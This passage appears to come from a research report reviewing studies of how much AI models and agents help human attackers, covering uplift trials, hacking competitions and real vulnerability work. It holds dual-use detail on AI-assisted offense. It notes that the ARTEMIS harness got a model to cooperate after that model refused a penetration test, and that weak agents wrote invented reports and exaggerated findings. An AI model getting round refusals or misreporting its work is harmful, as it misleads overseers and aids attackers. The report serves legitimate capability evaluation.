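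Participants first spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, though they could use a search engine. They then spent an hour using Llama on a different challenge of similar difficulty. The challenges came from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, and involved scouting the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining further privileges.

| Change in the hour with Llama | Novices | Experts |
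|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| Statistically significant | No | No |

These are relative changes. A 22% increase in phases completed might mean going from 1.0 phases to 1.22, so the figure can't be compared with RAND's 18 percentage points. No novice completed every phase of either challenge.

Because everyone used the model second, the change between the two hours combines several things:

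observed change = uplift + effect of going second + difference between the challenges

Participants used Llama in the second hour, which could have biased the results in either direction. Wan and colleagues note that participants may have applied what they learned in the first hour, making Llama look better than it was, and that the second hour sometimes ran into people's meetings, making it look worse. Some participants also waited for Llama to finish long answers they didn't need, so that the observers would have a complete record. Nobody can separate these effects afterwards, so the novices' 22% gain might come entirely from practice and the experts' 6% loss entirely from rushing.

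The researchers could have avoided most of this by giving half the participants the model in the first hour and the other half in the second. Suppose the true uplift is 5 points and practice adds 10 points to whatever people do second. People who get the model second score 15 points higher with it (5 + 10), and people who get it first score 5 points lower with it (5 − 10). The average of 15 and −5 is 5, the true uplift. Meta ran only the first half of that design, which in this example would have reported an uplift of 15. (The swap isn't perfect, since people who get the model first may remember what it taught them. Each half should also be split between the two challenges, in case one is easier.)

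Wan and colleagues describe the uplift as negligible for both groups. But they note in their table of limitations that the study could detect only large effects, because success rates varied so much and confounding was possible. The study is decent evidence that Llama 3 405B did not greatly improve anyone's hacking in an hour, but it shows little else, including whether there were smaller gains.

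The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. One said that the model evaluated possible next steps well but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". Others found that it slowed them down by being too helpful.

### Novices and experts reading compiled programs

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) ran a better-designed experiment on one part of the work, reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Each of 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two small programs in random order, with help from a language model on one of them, chosen at random. Unlike in Meta's study, practice therefore couldn't consistently favour the sessions with the model.

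Participants could ask a model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise a piece of code, rename its parts, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat. They couldn't run the programs. They had to explain in writing how to get at a secret file, and two researchers graded the explanations from 0 to 8. Basque and colleagues then divided each score by the minutes taken and called the result an understanding rate.

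With the model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The experts' average rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The novices' gain is the clearest evidence of uplift in any of these trials, but it is measured in points per minute, and participants decided when to stop. Someone who stops after 20 minutes with 2 points has a rate of 0.10, while someone who works for 75 minutes and gets 6 points has a rate of 0.08. The second result is much more useful to an attacker who needs to understand the whole program. So the 98% gain doesn't show that novices understood twice as much. They may have understood about the same amount in half the time, or somewhat more in somewhat less time.

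Basque and colleagues also say that novices with the model matched the experts, because they found no significant difference between the two groups. This is another form of the mistake in RAND's case, since failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. Several of the same researchers avoided it in the later *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), which says that an ordinary test for differences can't show that two groups are the same. They set a margin of one point in advance and tested whether an AI agent could be more than one point worse than the best humans.

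The experts saved a lot of time on code that implemented well-known algorithms, which the model could recognise. But they spent much longer on two pieces of custom code, so their overall speed hardly changed. Basque and colleagues think the model made experts redistribute their effort rather than reduce it.

The model also misled three participants by suggesting a memory bug that didn't exist. All three reported it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the relevant code. People who asked the model to find vulnerabilities tended to understand less. That may be because its answers were bad, or because people who were already confused were more likely to ask.

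### What the trials say about experts

These studies provide little evidence about how much a model helps experts. RAND deliberately studied people below expert level. Meta gave 31 experts an hour each with a 2024 chatbot, but its study couldn't separate the effect of assistance from that of practice. Basque and colleagues studied 24 self-described experts, with six years of experience on average, and compared their sessions with and without the model as if they came from separate groups. With that many participants, such a comparison has 80% power only for large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a model saving experts a fifth of their time.

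The tasks also couldn't show whether a model lets experts do things they couldn't do before, which is the most important question about experts. A skilled state team would want help with targets it can't break into today. Basque and colleagues designed their programs so that an expert could solve each within about an hour, which suits only a comparison of experts with novices.

The models are also out of date. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone. Three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) came within a point of the ten best human participants or beat them. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while those humans averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. This shows that the performance of an expert with a 2024 chatbot is a poor predictor of the performance of an expert with a 2026 agent. Nobody in the study worked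 with an agent, so we don't know what an expert would add. An expert might spot the agent's mistakes, or might only slow it down.

The closest thing to recent evidence comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition run by Hack The Box in which teams attempted 36 challenges in nine areas of security. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams with agents were much more productive, but less-skilled teams with agents had weaker results. According to MSSP Alert's *Security teams with AI agents and humans are most effective*, work went 4.1 times faster when highly skilled people used agents, and 1.4 times faster across all teams. The success rate was 16% for the best human-only teams and 27% with agents.

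This is the reverse of the pattern in the trials, where novices appeared to gain more. It could reflect a real difference between chatbots and agents, because a chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, which experts already have, while an agent supplies labour, which is more useful to someone who knows how to direct it. But the teams chose whether to use agents, and a strong team that had already built a good agent set-up might have done nearly as well without the agent. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but the organisers controlled only the challenges, not who used AI.

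The same selection problem affects Hack The Box's later results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI were faster but that the top human team solved more challenges. One exceptional team can decide that comparison, so it is weak evidence of how much AI would help a typical group of experts. Hack The Box's business is also training security professionals, which gives it an interest in finding that skilled people still matter.

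As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of experienced attackers working with 2026 AI agents. This is a serious gap because experienced attackers can do the most damage. Their uplift could be very large or close to zero, and either result would be consistent with all of these studies.

### Why nobody has run that trial

Part of the reason is the expert time required. The 18-point example needs 228 people, which at eight hours each is more than 1,800 hours. Fewer people would be needed if every expert worked on some targets with the agent and on others without it, because each expert would be compared with themselves and differences in skill would matter less. Recording the stages reached would also help, since it gives more information about each attempt than recording only success or failure.

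Control groups are also getting harder to find. *Cyborg evals* cites a February 2026 survey by METR, which measures AI abilities, of software developers in its own uplift research. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks AI helps with most, METR's estimate of uplift would be too low. Security experts may well do the same. Those who have spent a year directing agents may also be slower without one than they used to be, which would make uplift look larger because the control group would be worse than experts were before AI.

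Both *Cyborg evals* and *We need to get serious about uplift studies* therefore suggest comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody has to give up AI, and the comparison measures how much the new model adds to what attackers already have, which a company needs to know before every release. But it doesn't measure the help that both models provide. If experts succeed 60% of the time with the old model and 65% with the new one, the measured gain is 5 percentage points, even if the same experts would have succeeded only 20% of the time without AI. A series of such comparisons could show a small gain every time while the total kept growing, and the growth could go unnoticed unless somebody added up the gains.

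## What happened when both were tried on the same tasks

The best evidence about steering comes from people and agents attempting the same tasks. Six projects come close to this, including three not mentioned earlier in this report. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent called ARTEMIS with ten professionals on a university's live network. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers a student competition in which teams chose how much to leave to the model. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* is Hack The Box's report on its own NeuroGrid competition.

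| Project | Human alone | Model alone | Human with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, live competition | Not separated out | Yes, 12 configurations | Yes, mostly with a chat assistant |
| Xi and colleagues, student competition | No | Yes, but only two teams | Yes, 20 teams |
| RAND's trial and retest | Yes | Yes, with 2026 models | Yes, with 2025 chatbots |
| Reverse-engineering study and follow-up | Yes | Yes, mostly with newer models | Yes, with 2024 models |
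| Lin and colleagues, ARTEMIS | Yes | Yes | Only a few trials with hints |
| Hack The Box, NeuroGrid | Yes | No | Yes |

Two rows have all three arms, but in both, the best models working alone were newer than the models people had. The difference between the two scores would therefore reflect both the effect of the person and a year or two of progress in AI.

### A live competition

Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM, ran the closest comparison at a 24-hour competition on the university's campus. Its 17 challenges were worth 7,700 points. The organisers wrote them for the event, so no model could have learned the solutions beforehand. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got a chat assistant with a choice of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers logged 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

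Most of the participants were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a CTF competition, and only three rated as experts, based on their own survey answers. The results are therefore better evidence about novices and technically able non-specialists than about attackers a state would hire.

The researchers also gave the challenges to agents working alone. They paired each of four harnesses with each of the same three Claude models, for 12 configurations in total. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

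| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company's private agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent, built for CTF challenges | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent, built for CTF challenges | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The private agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second on the human scoreboard. It cost about $95 to run, including the failures, or roughly $8 for each challenge it solved.

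The same model solved from 3 to 12 challenges, depending on the harness. The two better harnesses let the model type ordinary commands and install whatever tools it needed. The two built for CTF challenges mostly restricted it to a fixed set of tools, and one of those tools couldn't exchange messages back and forth with a server, which some challenges required. Haiku 3.5, though, solved only three challenges even with the best harness.

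The agents had some advantages. Each got up to three attempts at a challenge, and with Sonnet 4.5 the budget rose from $3 to $5 to $10. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.6³). For Claude Code, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and reported the results of the best one. The second-place result came from the best of 12 configurations, most of which did far worse.

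People could also retry as often as they liked within the 24 hours, so the agent's retries don't make the comparison worthless. But a person who starts again still remembers their wrong idea, while a fresh run of an agent may not have it.

The speed comparison is less reliable. Tang and colleagues put the best agent's total running time at about four hours, but their average times per challenge add up to almost 15 hours over the 17 challenges. The four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on failures.

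### How people became the bottleneck

Only one human team beat the best agent, even though participants could use the same model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people often limited what they and the model achieved together.

Part of the problem was that people told the model too little. The researchers graded 1,430 of the participants' prompts and rated 23% as high quality and 38% as low quality, meaning they gave little or no information, context or constraints. An agent can open files and read error messages itself, but a model in a chat window receives an error message only if the person notices it, realises that it matters and pastes it in. People who had often used AI on security problems succeeded at 62% of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27% for people who hadn't.

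Many participants pasted the whole challenge into the chat assistant. The agents got much the same instruction and did well, so the strategy wasn't bad in itself. But an agent also runs the attack, while a chat assistant mostly returns advice and code that the person still has to make work.

When the first answer failed, low-scoring teams often pasted in the same challenge again. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine. It was a poor way to retry, because people usually stayed in the same chat, where the model could still see its previous wrong answer. (The paper gives a figure of 13% for how often this worked, but its appendix defines the same figure as a failure rate, so it is hard to know what to make of it.)

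Participants also tended to run commands without reading them. When the model suggested a next step, the median participant approved it or carried it out within 14 seconds. If the suggestion was wrong, the participant and the model continued in the wrong direction. The challenge writer saw the agents do the same when they worked alone.

Refusals probably mattered less than the participants thought. Several said refusals were the most frustrating part of using the assistant, but the logs contain only 19. Nearly all were responses to people with little experience of AI, one of whom had asked for a target's social security number.

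The chat window probably held the students back too. They worked through it while the agents had a harness, and the results above show how much a poor harness can hurt performance. A person who copies text between a chat and a terminal does the job of a harness, but slowly, and sometimes forgets to pass on the output. The same students might have done much better supervising Claude Code, but nobody tried that, so we can't tell from the study how much of the bottleneck was the person and how much was the chat window.

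### What skilled users added

The strongest participants told the model what they thought was going on, including which ideas looked promising, and picked out the observations that mattered. The model couldn't easily get this information by itself. For example, one high-scoring team told the model that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

In the challenge writer's review, one strong team working on a hard challenge with unfamiliar hardware asked the assistant pointed questions and solved the whole first part, which was further than any agent got. A second team added little of its own and, much like the agents, made no progress. On a coding challenge, the strong team only pasted in the description and did no better than the agents. How much that team added therefore varied by challenge, even with the same people and the same assistant. These examples come from a handful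 of logs, so they are only an illustration, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

Strong teams also chose better moments to step in. They tended to hand whole challenges to the AI early in the competition, collect the easy points, and then split the remaining challenges into smaller pieces. Weaker teams started with specific questions and ended up asking broad ones like "What should I try next?"

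Security knowledge and experience with AI both helped. Among people with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached at least a middling score. Among people with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. The groups were small and people rated themselves, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

The most direct evidence about steering comes from the five tasks the private agent failed. Its developers retried them alongside the agent, using the "pair hacking" described earlier, and solved two of them. This raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, which would have won the competition. A was 12 out of 17 (71%) and HA was 14 out of 17 (82%), so steering added about 12 percentage points.

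That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary expert. The helpers were the agent's developers, who knew how it tended to behave. The second round also gave the agent another attempt at each challenge, and it might have solved one of the two without help. The developers revisited only the failures, so steering could not have lowered the score. A fair test would also have had people steer the agent on the 12 challenges it could solve alone, since they might have led it away from a right answer.

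Still, luck probably doesn't explain the success described earlier, in which a human stopped the agent from wasting its budget on a program it couldn't open without a display. AutoPenBench found a much larger gain from human guidance, 42 points, but it tested a 2024 model that could do far less on its own.

### A second competition with a choice of modes

Xi and colleagues report on a 2025 competition that compared agents working alone with agents that people helped. Teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could work with a model through chat, build an agent and let it run on its own, or combine the two by stepping in when the agent got stuck.

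| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working through chat | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Agent with human help | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

This is the order we would expect if agents do better than chat and experts improve agents, but the comparison between the last two rows is based on five teams. The teams with unaided agents solved 5 and 6 challenges, and the teams that helped their agents solved 5, 9 and 9. Randomly reassigning those five scores to the two groups would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 30% of the time.

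The teams also chose their own mode, and a team that can build an agent probably knows more about security and programming than one that can't. The scoring rules may have affected the choice too. Judges gave only 30% of the marks for solving challenges and 50% for creativity, and autonomous approaches earned a bonus even if they solved nothing. Finally, the table leaves out the 16 of 38 teams that had no valid solution, so all three averages may be too high, and we can't tell which mode's average the missing teams would have lowered most.

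### Did people keep an edge in reverse engineering?

Tang and colleagues found that people did better than agents in only one category, reverse engineering. They report that the agents' solve rate was 10.47% lower, but this overstates the gap because it adds together the differences on three separate challenges. On average, a human team solved about 20% of the three challenges and an agent configuration about 17%, a difference of less than 4 percentage points.

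People have even that small lead only when the weak agents are included in the average. Claude Code and the private agent, both using Sonnet 4.5, each solved two of the three challenges, far more than the typical human team. People roughly kept up with the agents in this category, but the agents did better in most of the others.

Reverse engineering was harder for agents, plausibly because it often takes a long series of different tools, and a wrong idea early on can waste all the work that follows. People are also fairly good at noticing when they have reached a dead end. But some of the human advantage came simply from having a screen, as with the program that wouldn't open without a display.

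The competition that Xi and colleagues studied seems to show a bigger human contribution. On its three reverse-engineering challenges, teams using chat solved 12%, agents alone solved none (0 of 6), and agents with human help solved 44% (4 of 9). The last two figures are weak evidence because the samples are so small.

The best evidence comes from a newer study, in which Doria and colleagues gave nine models working alone the same two small programs that Basque and colleagues had given to 48 people. One program is a server with its own way of encoding messages, and the other stores encrypted files. As in the human study, the models could read the code but not run it. Every model had the same 61 tools and the same short instructions, with no advice about strategy, and attempted each program five times.

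At the end of a run, the agent wrote an explanation of how to access the secret file. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the explanation against seven points a full answer should contain. Three people audited 200 of its judgements and agreed with about 95% of them, so the grading looks reliable enough.

| | Server program (out of 7) | File program (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
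| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the three strongest models passed the one-point test, described earlier, on both programs. The weakest models often barely used their tools. In about 70% of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made no more than two useful tool calls but still wrote a full, mostly invented report.

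The comparison is demanding for the agents because the researchers picked the ten best people after seeing the results, and some of those ten probably did better than they usually would. The ten may not all have worked unaided. Doria and colleagues describe them as unaided in one passage, but the three groups in their results add up to all 48 participants on each program, and in the original study everybody had a language model for one of the two programs. The default model in that study was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025). It is so much weaker than the new agents that any help it gave probably doesn't affect the comparison much.

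Agents and people also read the programs differently. On the server program, 82% of the strong agents' moves between functions (the named blocks that make up a program) were jumps to unconnected code, compared with 7% for the best people. In 86% of their views, people were returning to code they had already seen, compared with 8% for the agents. Both looked at almost all of the program. Nobody in this study worked with an agent, so it did not test whether the two would make a good team, though a person's second look might catch something the agent missed.

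In another experiment, the researchers gave each model the whole program at once, translated back into readable code, so that it didn't have to find the pieces with tools. Gemma 4 31B, a free model that runs on a single graphics card, improved from 3.2 to 6.8 on the server program, matching the best people. An operator who knew only enough to prepare that code could have made a mediocre agent score like an expert. But the strongest models gained little or nothing, and Gemma did not reach the human standard on the file program.

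The two test programs are also very small. By contrast, 39% of the real Windows applications that the researchers sampled have too much code to fit in even a million-token context window. The test programs and their source code had also been public for some time, so some models may have seen them in training. The result is good evidence that people no longer have an advantage on small programs, but much weaker evidence about large ones.

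### RAND changed three things at once

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND published a retest that seems to settle the argument in favour of agents. They gave Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the challenges from RAND's original trial, in which almost nobody had solved the harder ones. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the original trial had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025.

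The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. This is close to autonomous mode, except that somebody had to notice when a process was stuck. The results are a fair guide to what a model can do for someone with no security skill.

We can't tell why the result changed so much, because the models were newer, an agent had replaced the chat window, and people were doing far less. RAND would need to fill in more of this table to separate the three effects.

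| | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a chat window | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Person steering an agent | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent with almost no help | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

The other studies give some idea of what the missing cells might contain. When Tang and colleagues kept the harness the same and replaced Haiku 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5, the best agent went from 3 solved challenges to 12. Haiku is also a smaller model, so not all of that gain is progress over time. The harness mattered about as much as the model, since the number of challenges Sonnet 4.5 solved varied over a similar range across the four harnesses. A 2025 model in a good harness might therefore have solved quite a few of RAND's challenges, even though people using the same model in a chat window failed at them.

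The effect of removing the person probably depends on who the person is. Someone who runs every command unread adds little except delay, so removing them should not hurt performance. The private agent solved two fewer challenges without the people who steered it. In RAND's retest, an expert could not have raised the success rate, because the agent had already solved everything. An expert could only have saved time or money, and the agent used little of either.

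RAND could cheaply fill in one of the empty cells by running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges. If the models solved most of the challenges, the original trial would seem to have measured the limits of the chat interface more than what 2025 models could do for attackers.

Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. I expect this is roughly right, but they ran the agent themselves rather than giving it to novices.

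One model came across the progress that a different model had made on the same target and used it to save time and money. This makes the times and costs a little less certain, because the second model's result was not entirely its own. The researchers treat this as a finding about real attacks, in which an agent might exploit what an earlier intruder left behind.

### ARTEMIS had no human-with-model arm

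Lin and colleagues tested people and agents on the most realistic target of any of these studies, a large university's live computer science network with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for vulnerabilities, then gave the same job to several agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a harness in which one model supervises a team of others. They scored each finding on how serious it was and how much skill it took.

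The better version of ARTEMIS came second, with 95 points. The top professional scored 111, and the average was 61. Nine of the 11 findings ARTEMIS submitted were real. Claude Code scored zero because its model refused the task, so the score reflects a safeguard and is weak evidence of its ability. ARTEMIS got the same model to cooperate.

According to the study's summary, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version came seventh out of 15, and only 55% of its findings were real.

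The professionals and ARTEMIS missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a page meant for a mouse and keyboard. ARTEMIS handled that kind of page badly and missed it. But it broke into an old server that the professionals couldn't get into because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page. The agent didn't need a browser. A professional working with ARTEMIS would probably have found both weaknesses.

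That guess is reasonable, but we can't quantify it from the study. With H at 61 points and A at 95, we know only that the uplift would be 34 points larger than the gain from steering. The published scores are equally consistent with professionals averaging 130 points with ARTEMIS, or averaging 80 because they spent their time checking false alarms. At 130, the uplift would be 69 points and the gain from steering 35. At 80, the uplift would still be 19 points, but steering would have lowered the agent's score by 15.

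The researchers did run a few trials that look like steering. They chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the cheaper version hints of varying strength. It found each one at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent could carry out these attacks but had mainly failed to spot the opportunities. This supports the idea that a good expert could help, but whoever wrote the hints already knew which machine had the flaw. An expert without that knowledge would have had to pick the machine out from 8,000, and would sometimes have sent the agent to the wrong one.

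### NeuroGrid had no model-alone arm

NeuroGrid, by contrast, compared people overseeing AI agents with people who had no agents. It can't show what an agent would have scored alone, or whether human oversight helped or hurt, although reports often describe it as a contest between AI and humans. Hack The Box itself writes that the top human team solved 36 of 36 challenges and "AI" solved 32.

The NeuroGrid comparison comes closer to measuring uplift, but self-selection is still a problem, and Hack The Box's 2026 competition suggests it could be a large one. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams there included agents, although agent accounts made up only 2.7% of all accounts. If strong teams were also the first to try agents at NeuroGrid, some of the apparent uplift comes from those teams' own skill.

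The headline number also gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anybody solved. Hack The Box says that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, a figure it got by averaging the ratios for each challenge. For example, suppose half of each group solves an easy challenge, for a ratio of 1, while 5% of teams with AI and 1% of teams without it solve a hard one, for a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3, but teams with AI solved only about 8% more challenges on average.

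Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The company reads this as a sign that elite humans can nearly match AI. That may be right, but the ratio could also have fallen because strong teams have fewer challenges left to solve, and the top 5% of 120 AI teams is only about six teams. The company also calls a 2.17-fold lead for elite AI teams in reverse engineering "near-parity", which overstates how close the human teams came.

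Even the perfect human score is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were 958 active human-only teams and only 120 with AI. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, the best team would still have come from the human-only group about 89% of the time.

Hack The Box could have added the missing arm without much difficulty by asking the AI teams to rerun their agents from the beginning with nobody helping. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they asked one of NeuroGrid's top AI teams to run its agent on their own challenges. That was the private agent that came second.

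## What a test of the model alone can miss

A model can fail almost every run in autonomous mode and still help an expert a great deal. An attack usually has many stages, and one failed stage makes the whole run fail.

Suppose an attack has eight stages and the agent passes each with probability 0.8. It finishes about 17% of runs (0.8^8). If an expert rescues three-quarters of the stages the agent would have failed, the chance of passing each stage rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, and the chance of finishing rises to about 66% (0.95^8). A successful run needs only about 1.3 rescues on average.

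| Agent's chance of passing each stage | Runs finished alone | Runs finished with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

Alone, the agent in the top row finishes about one run in 256, so a ten-run test would almost certainly record no successes. With the expert, it finishes a third of its runs. An agent that completes each stage 99% of the time finishes almost as often alone as with the expert, because there are few failures for the expert to fix.

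### When failures go together

These figures assume that stages are independent, meaning that failing one does not change the chance of failing another, and that the expert's rescues are independent too. Real failures often have a common cause. Suppose an evaluator tests every stage separately and finds that the agent passes all eight on 80% of networks and none on the other 20%. It still passes 80% of stages overall, but it finishes 80% of runs instead of the 17% expected if stages were independent.

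How much the expert adds then depends on why the agent fails. If the expert has to fix all eight stages separately on the bad networks, with a three-in-four chance at each, they succeed on about 10% of those networks (0.75^8), and the overall rate rises from 80% to 82%. But if all eight failures come from one wrong belief about the network, a single correction might fix everything. If the expert makes that correction three times in four, the overall rate rises to 95%. The expert may also be weak at the same stages as the agent, in which case three in four is too high an estimate.

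An agent can also fail at the same point on every run, which affects whether an attacker needs an expert at all. If the agent with the 17% success rate fails at random, six unaided runs give it a 67% chance of at least one success, about the same as one run with the expert. Retrying doesn't help if the same stage stops it every time. An evaluator can get some idea of which pattern applies by checking where the failed runs stopped. Failures scattered across the stages suggest that an attacker could succeed by retrying, while failures concentrated at one stage suggest that an expert would make a big difference.

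### A zero that saved months

In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif were building an attack on Google's Chrome browser. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how they left Claude alone to adapt an attack from a developer's test program to the real browser. Claude tried many strategies but did not find one necessary trick on its own. When the researchers gave it a four-word hint, it solved the problem immediately.

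Claude alone would have scored zero on an end-to-end test here. Yet the models did much of the slow work with very little guidance, such as repeatedly adjusting the attack until it was reliable. Three people working part-time finished in three months. Calif estimates that leading companies used to need six months to a year of full-time work to do the same. That estimate doesn't come from a measured control group, but even if it is double the true figure, the models saved a lot of work.

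Quang Luong, who found all the flaws in the chain, had almost no background in browser research. He probably would not have made progress quickly on his own, and Claude got stuck when it worked alone. This may be a real example of the case in which the person and the model each score zero but succeed together. Calif says that neither could have done it alone, but it reports letting Claude work alone on only one stage, and a newer model might get past that stage.

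### The Wiz and Irregular study

Test designers can also decide for the agent where to attack. To measure how much this matters, Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular built ten web challenges based on real security failures and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. In the main test, each agent got one website and had to find a flaw and recover a flag.

Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that AI agents solved nine of ten challenges. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. The evaluators then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find whatever they could. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead very far, whereas a human tester narrowed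 the search as interesting signs appeared.

A success in the broad test still cost no more than about $10, so the extra expense would matter little to a criminal. The challenges the agents no longer solved matter more, but Irregular doesn't say how many there were.

The difference between these two tests doesn't measure the value of an expert, because narrowing the scope is only one part of steering. Nobody in either test corrected the agents or told them to give up on an idea. An expert sometimes also has to widen the search. The challenge that no model solved required looking for leaked passwords in public code repositories, outside the target website, but the agents kept attacking the site itself in every run.

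The same thing happened in a real investigation. Wiz wanted to know how an intruder had got into a customer's server, and gave an agent a few web directories that an earlier scan had found. (Irregular says three, and Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* says about five.) The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed within those directories, and found nothing. In about five minutes, a human investigator then ran a wider scan, noticed a management page that the first scan had missed, and got in with its default password.

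The contrast is striking, but the investigator had advantages the agent lacked. They had watched the agent fail, so they already knew of several ideas that didn't work. Their scan also tried 350,000 possible addresses, compared with about 60,000 in the scan that produced the agent's directories. If people had given the agent only the server's address instead of those directories, it might have run a wider scan itself. The case is evidence that agents need human help, but it is at least as good evidence that a bad starting hint can hurt them.

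Wiz and Irregular conclude that human direction combined with AI execution is the best approach. That may well have been true of the 2025 models, but the study didn't test a person steering an agent through the challenges. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten challenges to check that they were fair, so adding a model could have saved that tester time but couldn't have raised the success rate.

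The flags also made the agents look more useful than they would be on a real target. Without a flag to show when they had succeeded, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones. A flag therefore replaces some of the judgment an expert would provide. Unlike the other effects in this section, this one can make a good autonomous score overstate what someone without expertise would get from the same agent.

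### Who did what in real vulnerability research

Researchers who have used AI to find flaws in widely used software sometimes explain what they and the model each contributed. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a flaw in Linux in May 2025. Im's *Copy Fail* (2026) describes another Linux flaw, whose discovery began with an idea from Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, by three researchers who sign as anas, ryan and thai, explains how they developed an attack on a popular web server. Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) describes an attack on Chrome by researchers at XBOW.

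| Account | What the people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Heelan, Linux, 2025 | Chose the code and the type of flaw; picked out the true report | Found a flaw he hadn't known about |
| Im, Linux, 2026 | Chose the area and supplied one key observation | Searched the area in about an hour and found the flaw |
| Calif, nginx, 2026 | Chose which obstacle to attack; caught false claims | Found the flaw; built and tested the attacks |
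| Dolan-Gavitt, Chrome, 2026 | Chose targets, challenged results, redirected searches, decided which parts to join | Searched the code, tested ideas, built the parts |

Heelan's account has the best numbers. He used OpenAI's o3 without tools or an agent harness. To test it, he gave it about 3,300 lines of code containing a flaw he had already found by hand, told it which type of flaw to look for, and ran it 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and made 28 false reports. These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs.

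Although only 1% of the 100 runs succeeded, Heelan noticed that one of their reports described a different flaw, which nobody had known about. He puts the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. If each report took 15 minutes to check, an expert would need more than 12 hours to find one real flaw, which is worthwhile for a serious flaw in Linux. Someone who couldn't tell the true report from the false ones couldn't have used it.

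Heelan also learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the earlier flaw wasn't good enough. A test that only checks for a flag would not have recorded that benefit.

In the Theori case, all the expert help came before the run. Lee had studied how part of the Linux encryption code handles certain data, and suspected that researchers had overlooked a source of flaws there. He then used an AI tool called Xint Code to search the whole area, with a three-sentence instruction that included his observation. About an hour later, the tool reported the flaw, which had been open to attack for nearly ten years.

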